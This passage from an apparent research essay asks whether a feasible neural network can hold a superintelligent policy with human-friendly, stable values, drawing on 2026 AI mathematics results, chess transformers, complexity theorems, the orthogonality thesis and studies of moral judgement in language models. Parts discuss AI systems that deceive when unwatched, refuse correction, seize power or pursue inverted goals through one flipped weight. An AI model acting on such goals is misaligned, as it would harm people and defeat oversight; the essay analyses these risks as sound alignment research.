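The evidence from mathematics is more direct. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that had been open for about 90 years. In October it released its solutions to 372 open problems, and proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP followed in November. djbinder (2026) concludes in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that the best AI systems are now superhuman at solving open mathematical problems.

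VP ≠ VNP is a good example because mathematicians had worked on it since the 1970s and already had a detailed plan for proving it with algebraic geometry. The AI system did not simply carry out that plan. As Fortnow explains on Computational Complexity, Anthropic's proof uses essentially none of it. The proof splits the problem into two cases and settles one with an argument about the rank of matrices and the other by diagonalization, a technique that constructs an object differing from every item on a list.

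According to a report cited in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), the mathematician Levent Alpöge guided Anthropic's Claude for months to get the Riemann proof, while most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. The Riemann proof is evidence about a person and an AI system working together, so the October results are better evidence about what AI systems can do largely by themselves.

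Proving theorems is also only one kind of task, and an unusual one, because a program such as Lean can check each step. A system can therefore try thousands of ideas and discard the ones that fail, but nobody has a similar check for a business strategy or a peace treaty.

Even in mathematics, the systems are not better than people at everything. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, Aaronson's wife, who had spent years trying to prove the unique games conjecture. She called the paper containing OpenAI's proof "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". Aaronson thought at the time that no human had understood more than a few of the October proofs.

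The pace of change in AI is a reason not to read too much into such weaknesses. Fortnow recalls on Computational Complexity that in 2022 he thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his informal proofs, and did not imagine that it would find the proofs itself in less than five years.

The mathematics results therefore establish the premise for one important field. It remains an extrapolation for nearly all tasks that matter, though a more reasonable one than when the brain was the main evidence.

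### The cost of simulation

The premise about cost fails if the transformer simulates a brain one operation at a time. The calculation for an hour of human thought is as follows:

1. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, an hour takes 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations.
2. If the transformer writes one token per operation, it writes 3.6 × 10¹⁸ tokens. The known constructions need more than this, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.
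3. Each token takes a model like K3 about 2 × 10¹¹ operations, so the total is about 7 × 10²⁹.
4. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ operations per second would need about 23,000 years.

Almost all of this work is waste, because the network performs 200 billion operations to simulate one. If every operation in the forward pass did as much useful work as an operation in Carlsmith's hypothetical brain program, an hour of thought would take far fewer tokens:

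| Computing power of the brain (FLOP/s) | Operations per hour | Tokens at 2 × 10¹¹ operations each |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 180,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ | 18 million |
| 10¹⁷ | 3.6 × 10²⁰ | 1.8 billion |
| 10²¹ | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 18 trillion |

The number of sequential steps isn't the main problem. A neuron takes about a millisecond to fire, so the brain can take at most about 3.6 million sequential steps in an hour. A 93-layer network that handled one step per layer could match that in about 39,000 tokens. The brain gets most of its computing power from working in parallel, as a transformer does.

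Passing information from one step to the next is harder. Recording whether each of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons is firing takes about 86 billion bits, or about 5 billion tokens, while K3's context holds about a million. A transformer whose only changing memory is a context of that size therefore can't imitate a brain neuron by neuron. It would need a more compact method that keeps its knowledge in the weights and writes down only intermediate conclusions, as a person does when working through a problem on paper. No one has proved that human-level thought can take this form.

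If the model can run other programs, most of the overhead disappears. It can write a program once and have an ordinary computer run it at full speed, using files for memory. The network then represents only part of the policy, but the strongest systems already work this way.

### How many tokens the proofs took

Measurements from real systems don't depend on a simulation's assumptions. The research group Epoch AI notes that AI companies have disclosed little about how they obtained their most impressive results. No token count for VP ≠ VNP seems to be public, and the best first-hand figures are for Navier–Stokes.

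According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents running the same internal model found the solution about 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. The work took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens, an average of roughly 40 tokens per second for each agent. GPT-6 Astra then spent another 17 hours writing and checking the Lean version.

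People steered this effort without supplying the mathematics. OpenAI's staff gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem. After about 100 agents had solved a related problem, the staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. The staff also used another AI tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the rest.

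Smaller efforts have also produced new mathematics. *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but improved a known result about it. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the zeros of the function it concerns lie where they would if the hypothesis were true, and Claude raised this lower bound to 67.2%. It used 31 million output tokens and about 60 subagents. The staff member who prompted it was not a mathematician and mostly sent encouragement. A later Anthropic project used about six billion tokens to write a Lean version of the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

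These counts convert into an equivalent amount of brain time, at 200 billion operations per token and 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a brain:

| Result | Output tokens | Operations | Equivalent time for one brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| New bound on the zeros | 31 million | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.7 hours |
| Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | 6 billion | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 2 weeks |
| Navier–Stokes | 130 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 10 months |

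The last column could be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more. The companies don't disclose the size of their internal models, so the table uses K3's compute per token, and it leaves out the compute needed to read messages and documents. Carlsmith's central estimate may also be far off. But even if the ten-month figure were a hundred times too low, the total would be about 80 years of one brain's time, which is less than mathematicians have collectively spent on Navier–Stokes.

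The Navier–Stokes solution was also affordable. OpenAI executives put its cost in the millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). This is consistent with the list price for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, which The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* gives as $50 per million output tokens. At that price, 130 billion tokens would cost $6.5 million. OpenAI estimated that the tokens for ten other results, announced in August, would cost about $2,000 in total, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

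If the internal models are transformers, as almost all large language models are, these results show directly that a feasible network can hold a policy that is superhuman at proving theorems. In that case, the argument doesn't need a simulation for theorem proving.

### Chess without search

Chess shows how much of a long computation can fit into a single forward pass. Strong chess programs look ahead through many possible continuations, but in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to choose moves without doing so.

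The training positions came from 10 million games that people had played on Lichess.org. For every legal move in every position, the chess program Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken a single computer about 24 years. The largest network had 270 million parameters and 16 layers. Given a position and a possible move, it learned to predict which of 128 ranges Stockfish's estimate fell into. To play, it evaluates each legal move separately, usually about 30, and picks the one with the highest expected chance of winning.

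The network can't simply have memorised the answers. An estimate with 128 possible values carries up to 7 bits, so the training set holds up to 107 billion bits. At Morris and colleagues' 3.6 bits per parameter, the network can store about 1 billion. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, although only 1.33% of the starting positions appeared in its training data.

In fast games against people on Lichess, the network reached an Elo rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs its rating was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues also held a tournament between programs, with and without search:

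| Player | Looks ahead? | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 270 million parameters | no | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, value network only | no | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network only | no | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero | yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per move | yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

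A player rated 400 Elo points above an opponent can expect to score about 91%. The transformer is therefore well behind Stockfish, the program it learned from. Search raised the ratings of AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero by more than 400 points each, so a single evaluation captures much of the value of search, but not all of it.

The transformer's input is the current position without the history of the game, so it can't detect when a position is about to occur for the third time, which allows a draw. When many moves win easily, the network puts them all in its top range of winning chances, and it may switch between plans without ever finishing the game. Ruoss and colleagues therefore let Stockfish choose the move when the network gave each of its top five moves a more than 99% chance of winning, so the rating against people includes a little search. They suggest that this indecision may partly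 explain the low rating against other programs, which don't resign in lost positions as people do. According to a chess master who looked at its games, the network also makes occasional tactical mistakes.

Better design has since reduced the gap. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Daniel Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, describes a transformer adapted to chess. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that it outperforms their own transformer at a similar size and with less computation. In one position, its 240-million-parameter version finds the only move that saves a draw.

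Extra layers helped only up to a point. When Ruoss and colleagues compared small networks with the same number of parameters, those with 2 layers solved 55% of the puzzles, those with 16 layers 81% and those with 32 layers 80%. Training may have failed to make good use of the additional 16 layers, so the result doesn't show that 16 are enough for perfect play.

### Perfect play and perfect prediction

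Theorems limit what a superintelligent policy could achieve, but these limits apply to every agent, including people. For example, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that perfect play in chess on an $n \times n$ board takes exponential time. So a transformer can't play perfectly on boards of every size, even with a polynomial number of tokens.

The theorem doesn't limit play on the ordinary chessboard, which has a fixed size and allows roughly 10⁴⁴ positions. A table listing a move for every position would be too large to store, but nobody has proved that perfect play needs one. Superhuman play doesn't have to be perfect anyway, since Deep Blue beat the world champion without solving chess.

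Shane Legg proved a different kind of limit in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). A predictor reads a sequence of bits one at a time and guesses the next bit. It learns a sequence if all its guesses are right from some point on. Legg proved that if a computable predictor $p$ learns every sequence with a Kolmogorov complexity of at most $n$ bits, then

$$K(p) \ge n - c$$

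for some constant $c$. A predictor that can learn all sequences up to a certain complexity must therefore be about that complex itself.

The proof builds a sequence on which the predictor's every guess is wrong. For example, one predictor might always guess whichever bit has been more common so far, and guess 0 if there is a tie. It guesses 0 first, so the proof makes the first bit 1. It then guesses 1, so the proof makes the second bit 0. Continuing this way gives 101010…, a very simple sequence. The same method works against any predictor, because a program only slightly longer than the predictor can run it and output the opposite of each guess.

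K3's weights hold about 11 trillion bits, so there must be a sequence of about that complexity, or less, that K3 can't learn to predict. The same is true of a person, if a computer could simulate the person's brain. Legg also proved that predictors with complexity only slightly above $n$ can learn every sequence of complexity up to $n$, so powerful predictors are still possible under the theorem. But no short program can learn everything, which is a reason to expect that a superintelligent policy needs a large network or a great deal of stored data. The paper also uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to show that, for any consistent mathematical system, there is a level of power beyond which the system can't prove that a given predictor is that powerful, even when it is.

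Other researchers have used similar diagonal arguments to prove that language models must sometimes give false answers. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) cautions that what such theorems mean in practice needs careful discussion. A sequence designed to defeat a particular predictor may never occur in ordinary use.

Hard search problems are more common. Fortnow's example, on the blog Computational Complexity, is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, and if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method works for social networks and groups of every size. But Fortnow points out that even if P ≠ NP, programs and neural networks could do well on the cases people care about. Codebreaking is an exception, because the designer of a cipher chooses hard cases. A superintelligent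 policy might be unable to break a well-designed cipher, but it would still be superintelligent if it did much better than people at nearly everything else.

### The argument from the cost of a forward pass

In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) argue that language models can't carry out tasks above a certain complexity or check whether another system has done them correctly. They estimate that a forward pass on an input of $N$ tokens, with vectors of width $d$, takes about $N^2 d$ operations, whatever the input means. On a model with 3 billion parameters, they measured 109 billion operations for every 17-token input they tried, whether it asked for an explanation of renewable energy or the solution to an equation.

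They conclude that a model must fail if a task needs more operations than this. By their theorem, a model given a prompt of length $N$ that contains a task of complexity $n^3$ or higher, with $n < N$, "will unavoidably hallucinate". The proof uses the time-hierarchy theorem, by which a computer can solve some problems in about $n^3$ steps but not in about $n^2$.

A model runs a new forward pass for every token it writes, so its total computation grows with the length of its reasoning. The main mistake is to treat the computation in one pass as the total for a whole answer. By the same logic, a laptop couldn't sort a long list, because each of its instructions does only a small, fixed amount of work. With a polynomial number of tokens, a transformer can solve every problem in P, including problems that take $n^3$ or $n^{10}$ steps.

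Sikka and Sikka intuitively don't think that reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, overcome the limit, but they leave a more rigorous analysis to later work. One of their reasons is that each step still has the same limited complexity. This doesn't matter if the model can divide the task into small enough steps, as the simulation of a Turing machine does.

The paper's other reason is that models generate far too few reasoning tokens for many complex tasks. This is a real practical limit. The question is again whether the overhead of a simulation is manageable, which depends on the task and the token budget. Those budgets have grown enormously: 14 months after the paper appeared, OpenAI's agents wrote 130 billion tokens for one problem.

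Sikka and Sikka also cite an Apple study in which reasoning models failed on large versions of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs one at a time. With 20 discs, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves, so even at one token per move it would nearly fill K3's context. A person making one move per second would need 12 days without a break. But a model that can write and run code can use a short program to print the whole solution instead of listing the moves itself.

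Some of their other examples don't support the theorem even for a single pass. Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices takes $n^3$ multiplications by the schoolbook method. A prompt containing both matrices has at least $2n^2$ tokens, so $N^2$ is at least $4n^4$. For $n = 100$, that is 400 million, compared with a million multiplications. Matrix multiplication is also in TC0, so its depth isn't an obstacle either.

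Sikka and Sikka use the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, to argue that checking can be harder than solving. They calculate that confirming the best route through 20 cities means comparing about 10¹⁷ routes, but this assumes that the checker uses no shortcuts. A 1962 method by Michael Held and Richard Karp finds the shortest route for $n$ cities in about $n^2 2^n$ steps, or about 400 million for 20 cities. The number of steps still grows exponentially, so for large enough $n$ the problem is infeasible for people and ordinary computers as well as for transformers.

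Checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* gives the example of splitting a large number into prime factors, which is very hard, although anyone can check the factors by multiplying them. Similarly, Lean can check a mathematical proof that took thousands of agents several days to find, and the agents can use its error messages to correct their mistakes.

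The argument is partly right, because a model that must answer immediately will fail on some tasks that it could do by reasoning in writing or using tools. The theorems about TC0 describe this limit more precisely. And for any machine, some tasks require more operations than it has time to perform.

Sikka and Sikka limit their claim to individual models and accept that several models working together can do more. But a single model with enough memory and time can write each model's messages in turn and read them back. So if a group of models can exceed the limit by exchanging text, a single model can do so with a chain of thought.

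## Whether human-friendly values fit in the same network

A network with enough computing power and memory for a superintelligent policy could have very different goals. One that plans well enough to run a hospital could also plan an attack on it. A friendly superintelligent policy can exist at a feasible size only if friendly goals are compatible with high intelligence and fit in the network alongside everything else it must store.

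### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that an agent with almost any level of intelligence can have almost any final goal, meaning something it pursues for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis because it treats intelligence and goals as two axes at right angles. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. On this view, a very intelligent machine could have the final goal of counting the grains of sand on an island.

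Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013) restates the orthogonality thesis as an existence claim: "High-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals". He excludes goals that are unmanageably complex or that refer to the agent's own intelligence. Anyone who denies the claim for some other goal must hold that no efficient algorithm could pursue that goal, and that a society with a million years and huge resources would fail to build one.

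The orthogonality thesis applies to kind goals as much as to cruel or pointless ones, though people usually cite it as a warning. It doesn't establish how likely any of these goals are. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticises writers who move from the possibility of hostile AI to the claim that it is likely. Bostrom notes that the thesis doesn't mean it would be easy to give a superintelligence a goal that respects humans.

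### A planner and an evaluation

Armstrong supports the claim by joining two programs. Suppose a superintelligent system, which he calls an Oracle, accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. A much less capable program with some goal could ask it what each available action would lead to, then take the action that serves the goal best. Together they are a superintelligent agent with that goal. As a policy, the pair is

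$$\pi(h) = \arg\max_a \sum_o P(o \mid h, a)\, U(o)$$

where $h$ is the history, $a$ an action and $o$ an outcome. The planner supplies the probabilities $P$, and the evaluation $U$ gives each outcome a number for how good it is.

Suppose a village lies below a cracked dam that has a 10% chance of bursting tonight. If $U$ is −1,000 for a flood with people at home and −1 for a night in a shelter, staying has an expected value of −100 and evacuating −1, so the policy evacuates the village. If $U$ counts only disturbed nights, the policy leaves everyone at home, even though its predictions are the same.

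A single transformer can hold both parts and alternate between them in its chain of thought. It needs enough storage for the two combined, and the time it takes depends on how many plans it has to evaluate. If a model of Kimi K3's size spends 11,000 tokens judging each of 1,000 plans, the judging takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ operations per second would finish in about two seconds.

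This gives a friendly policy only if an evaluation can express someone's idea of friendliness. In the comments on *Value is Fragile*, a 2009 essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, Wei Dai describes a program that picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. No numbers for A, B and C reproduce these choices, because $U(A)$ would have to be greater than itself. Other commenters replied that one could score each choice together with the options on offer. This always works, since one can give 1 to whatever the policy does in each situation and 0 to everything else. But such an evaluation only restates the policy, so the planner adds nothing. Planning helps when the evaluation is much simpler than the policy. In chess, for example, the definition of checkmate is much simpler than a policy for playing well.

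Armstrong argues that if engineers can build human-level AI, they could give it any goal that some person has had, for instance by copying that person's mind in software. Kind and capable people exist, so kindness is compatible with at least human-level intelligence. The argument doesn't depend on utility functions, which people and neural networks may not have.

The evaluation must also be quick enough to use. Armstrong excludes goals that an agent would need twenty years to check. Most human judgements are much faster. At Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing speed, a minute of thought takes 6 × 10¹⁶ operations, as many as K3 uses for 300,000 tokens. It is harder to judge an outcome that no person could take in, such as the effects of a new legal system over a century. The evaluation would have to rely on a summary, which could leave out something important.

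Finally, the goal must not undermine the intelligence, as Bostrom's example of an urgent desire to be stupid would. Concern for people has no such effect. A friendly policy would do worse than a ruthless one at the tasks it refused, such as designing a plague, but a policy can refuse a few tasks and still be superintelligent, because it only has to excel at nearly all tasks that matter.

### Whether intelligence would change the goal

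Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the usual argument for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. A superintelligence has more general intelligence than people, so it exceeds them in virtually every domain, which should include thinking about ethics. But the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to reach a given goal. People can reflect on their goals and revise them, even if they grew up with a single trivial goal such as counting sand. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a machine with greater general intelligence couldn't do the same.

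Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that such a machine could reflect on its goal but would judge any alternative by the goal it already has. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips would switch to protecting ecosystems only if that would produce more paperclips, which it usually wouldn't. He allows that the machine would change its goal in special cases, such as when a stronger AI threatens to destroy it and its paperclips but offers 10¹⁷ paperclips for the change.

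The reply assumes an agent with one definite final goal. Häggström doubts that people have one, and a trained network might not either. He also leaves open whether there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's goals. But the objection is a problem mainly for the claim that hostile superintelligence is possible. If reflection tends to make intelligent agents ethical, friendly ones should be easier to get. Müller and Cannon mention an exception, which is that ending the human species might turn out to be the most ethical course.

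### How complicated human values are

Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in several essays between 2007 and 2011 that human values are too complicated for a short formula. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), he imagines a device that brings about whatever outcome its user specifies. The user's mother is in a burning building. The device doesn't understand English, so the user sets it to maximise her distance from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the user forbids explosions, the mother falls from a window and breaks her neck. Forbidding one bad outcome at a time would eventually produce a lookup table of the user's judgements about every possible future.

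The user cares about the mother's life, but also about her health, her state of mind, the family dog and much else. Yudkowsky accepts that a finite description could cover all of one person's judgements, because a brain is finite, but he points out that the description need not be short. Arbital's *Complexity of value* makes the claim more specific. It cites the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people value for their own sake, such as life, knowledge, love and freedom, and claims that one page of Python code couldn't encode the list.

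In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky added that losing a single component of human values could make the future worthless. Without the human dislike of boredom, for example, a system might repeat one excellent experience forever. In the comments, he compared a good future to a winning lottery ticket because it is a small target in a huge space of possibilities. If a description of human values took 1,000 bits and every bit mattered, random bits would be right with probability $2^{-1000}$.

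The fragility of human values is a reason not to expect a network to acquire good ones by luck. It doesn't suggest that they need a large network, because a thousand correct bits take up as much memory as a thousand wrong ones. Fragility matters more for stability, because it affects what happens when a system with slightly wrong values optimises hard.

### The genome as an upper bound

The human genome limits how much information people's inborn values can contain. It has about three billion base pairs, and each is one of four types, which takes two bits to record:

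$$3 \times 10^9 \times 2 \text{ bits} = 6 \times 10^9 \text{ bits} = 750 \text{ megabytes}$$

The genome also holds instructions for the liver, the bones and the rest of the body. At 2 bits per parameter, the whole genome would take up three billion parameters, about a thousandth of K3. People carry two copies of the genome, but the copies are so similar that the second adds little information.

However, the genome is a recipe for a brain, not a finished brain. A network would have to either carry out the recipe or store the result, which could be far larger than the recipe. For example, a short program can print a trillion digits of pi, but storing those digits takes about 415 gigabytes.

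People also acquire values through learning and culture. Children with very similar genomes grow up with different views about arranged marriage or eating pork, and Häggström notes that social and cultural forces influence people's goals. The size of the genome therefore isn't an upper bound on the information in adult values. Adding Landauer's estimate of lifetime memory would raise the total to 7 billion bits, but that estimate is probably too low. The brain's full storage capacity would be a safer bound, but it may be thousands of times K3's capacity, which would make the bound too loose to help.

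Including culture makes the calculation an estimate instead of a proof, but the margin is wide. Landauer's figure and the genome combined come to 7 billion bits, and even a hundred times that, 700 billion bits, would take up only an eighth of K3's parameters.

A superintelligent policy would need much of this information anyway, because to predict people it must know what they enjoy, resent and forbid in different societies. In an online debate about GPT-4 and human values, one commenter argued that the relevant measure is a goal's complexity given the system's model of the world. This is written $K(U \mid W)$, the length of the shortest program that computes the evaluation $U$ using the world model $W$. If $W$ contained a trillion concepts, including "what people would approve of if they knew the facts", 40 bits would be enough to pick that one out. The trillion is an invented figure, and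 this short description depends on the model having such a concept in a usable form.

### Moral judgement in language models

Experiments test how well language models have learned what people approve of. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) tested five models on a story about a physician who finds fraudulent billing and either says nothing or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. The models rated the physician's character and motives from 1 to 6, as two groups of 125 and 742 people had done in earlier research. For each version of the story, each model answered as 200 invented people matched to each human group.

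Across the four versions, the models' average ratings of moral character had correlations of 0.90 to 0.95 with those of the smaller human group. This is less impressive than it sounds, because it compares only four averages. Llama-3.1-8B had a correlation of 0.92 even though it rated silence and going to the newspaper almost identically. The models also disagreed with people about the physician's motives. The table shows how much each average rating changed when the physician reported the fraud instead of staying silent:

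| Rater | Moral character | Sense of duty | Wish to help others | Wish to harm a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +1.23 | +2.55 | −0.01 | +0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +1.12 | +1.74 | +1.74 | −0.20 |
| GPT-4o | +2.27 | +3.62 | +2.60 | −0.15 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | +2.21 | +4.95 | +2.15 | +0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.62 | +0.62 | +0.65 | +0.26 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +2.61 | +3.93 | +3.52 | −0.38 |

People approved of whistleblowers but didn't think they were any more eager to help, and suspected them of being more hostile. The models rated whistleblowers as much more helpful. A system that rated them the same way would rank these actions much as people do, but might make mistakes when the judgement depends on the motive.

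Small changes in wording cause other mismatches. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes moral scenarios that people and models had rated nearly identically. After the researchers reworded them, people's new ratings correlated at only 0.54 with the old ones, while GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 changed their ratings much less. The models had apparently missed differences in meaning that mattered to people. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) found the opposite fault in seven models. Adding emotional cues reversed up to 20% of their judgements about which of two claims was reasonable, though the more capable models were less susceptible.

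The match also varies between countries. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' moral scores with answers to the World Values Survey and a Pew Research Center survey. On the World Values Survey, a Gemma model's scores correlated strongly and positively with local opinion in many countries, while some large Llama models had correlations near or below zero. No model did consistently well on the Pew survey.

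Other researchers have looked for moral concepts inside the networks. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Karami and colleagues that a weighted sum of the numbers in a model's middle layers could identify which moral foundation a text involved. Moral foundations are broad concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty. The paper also cites evidence that models' judgements of particular cases often don't match the principles they endorse.

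These models therefore contain a rough version of ordinary moral judgement, which takes up little space. Llama-3.1-8B has eight billion parameters, so at 2 bits each, it holds about 16 billion bits of knowledge on all subjects, including morality. Its judgement of the physician was poor, but K3 has 350 times as many parameters.

### The dispute over GPT-4

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that GPT-4 had made one part of the alignment problem look easier than MIRI's researchers had expected, namely specifying a function that reliably distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones. Nate Soares of MIRI had illustrated this problem with the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. GPT-4, by contrast, usually did what users meant, and its answers to moral questions were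 close to an average person's. Barnett suggested that a successor could serve as an explicit "human value function" in a larger system, but he did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Barnett's post that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He thinks the hard part is making it want those things, and the more complex they are, the more information has to get into its preferences correctly. He also wouldn't want a model of how people talk about morality to control a superintelligence. He would prefer it to value low impact and accepting correction, but he thinks the training data can't supply these values because people don't have them. Another commenter answered that people write about these ideas, so a model can learn the concepts.

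Other participants argued about how useful a short pointer to human values is. A line of code that calls GPT-4 and asks what is good takes very few bits. A critic responded that a line that dials a random phone number and asks whoever answers is just as short, and that nobody thinks it solves the problem. Defenders of Barnett replied that a stranger is slow and doesn't know the context, while a language model could be part of the system and share all its knowledge.

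The distinction between knowing what people value and caring about it matters less for whether a suitable network exists than for how to train one. Suppose a network predicts a score $s$ for how much people would approve of each plan, then carries out the plan with the highest $s$. Flipping the sign of a single weight can be enough to make it maximise $-s$ instead, and so choose the plan people would hate most. The changed network is the same size and contains the same information about morality, so good answers to moral questions can't prove that a network is friendly. But if a planner and a good enough evaluation both fit in a network, so does the connection that makes the planner choose the plans rated highest.

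One commenter asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and doesn't share them. To share them, a policy would have to act on them across all histories, including those in which nobody is watching. Moral questionnaires cover only a tiny part of those histories.

### What "human-friendly" means

"Human-friendly" has no agreed definition. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* uses "Friendly" to mean benevolent, but others would settle for a system that follows instructions or one that behaves acceptably. How much the network has to contain depends on the definition.

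An obedient system needs to identify who may give it instructions and understand what those instructions mean. It doesn't need to settle moral disputes, and it can ask when an instruction is unclear. Much of the information it needs can therefore come from its input instead of its weights. Current models already follow most everyday instructions as their users intend, which makes it very likely that obedience fits in a feasible network. But obedience alone doesn't make a system friendly to people in general, because the system could be obeying a dictator.

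Shared values are much more demanding. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith grants that a "sovereign" AI might need exactly the right values. Yudkowsky uses this term for an AI that people could trust to shape the whole future even if it accepted no correction. People's present views conflict, but Yudkowsky proposes using what they would want if they knew more and had thought longer, which he calls coherent extrapolated volition.

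The information for this would come from human brains, but working out the answer could take an enormous amount of computation. At 10¹⁵ operations per second per brain, simulating one year of reflection by eight billion people would take 2.5 × 10³² operations. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ operations per second would need eight million years. A good shortcut may exist, but no existing person or machine shows that one does, so it is unknown whether values in this sense fit in a feasible network.

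Acceptable behaviour leaves more room for error, because many different policies qualify. Carlsmith, who wrote the essay shortly before joining Anthropic, compares it to recognising cats in photographs, where a program can be reliable enough without agreeing with people about every picture. An AI could have strange motives and still be safe if it refused to deceive people or seize power in the situations it actually met. People's values also differ, yet most people aren't trying to wipe out humanity. Values that are human-friendly in this sense very probably fit in the network too. But Carlsmith thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on an AI smarter than people to turn down power if its motives were that strange.

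## Whether those values can be stable

A network can give kind answers to nearly every ordinary question and still have values that fail on unusual inputs, during long reasoning or when the system changes itself. Because its weights are fixed, its policy stays the same throughout a task and only the history changes. A model that starts a task honestly and ends it dishonestly is therefore following a single policy that maps some long histories to dishonest actions.

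### The price of smoothness

If a network is right on every input, not only on average, a typo or a change of name can't turn a good decision into a bad one. One way to achieve this is to make the network smooth, so that small changes in its input cause only small changes in its output.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that smoothness costs parameters. Suppose the labels in a data set contain random noise with an average squared size of σ², and a network with $p$ parameters fits $n$ examples of $d$ numbers each with an average squared error of at most σ² − ε. Then, ignoring logarithmic factors,

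$$\text{Lip}(f) \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

where Lip(f), the Lipschitz constant, is the fastest rate at which the output changes with the input. About $n$ parameters are enough to fit the examples, but a smooth fit needs about $n \times d$. For a million examples of 1,000 numbers each, that is a billion parameters instead of a million.

The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions which means that any smooth function is close to its average on nearly all inputs. If the labels are +1 or −1 at random, a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ takes at least one of these values so rarely that its chance of matching all the labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A network with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ noticeably different functions, again ignoring logarithmic factors, so one of them is likely to fit the labels only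 if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$. This bound is close to the best possible, because a sum of smooth bumps, one centred on each example, can fit the labels with only $n(d+1)$ parameters.

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with experiments on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. They guessed that the images vary in 15 to 150 independent ways, which means that a network needs one to ten million parameters to be robust under the law. Networks in the experiments had become robust at between 200,000 and three million. For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, similar reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, more than any network trained for robustness on ImageNet had at the time. They call these estimates highly speculative.

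The law depends on how the inputs are distributed. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) extends it to distributions in which extreme inputs are more common, but the guarantee becomes weaker when a network has many more parameters than examples. In the example with a million inputs of 1,000 numbers each, the weaker guarantee requires about 32 million parameters instead of a billion, ignoring constant factors.

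For values, the assumption about noise matters most. Suppose people judge a million moral cases and 5% of their judgements are slips. The law applies to a network that fits both the slips and the considered judgements. A network that learned only the pattern behind the judgements would have an error equal to the noise, so the law would set no minimum size for it. Even memorising the judgements may be feasible. A billion noisy judgements that vary in 1,000 independent ways would take about a trillion parameters, fewer than Kimi K3 has.

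### Robust classification

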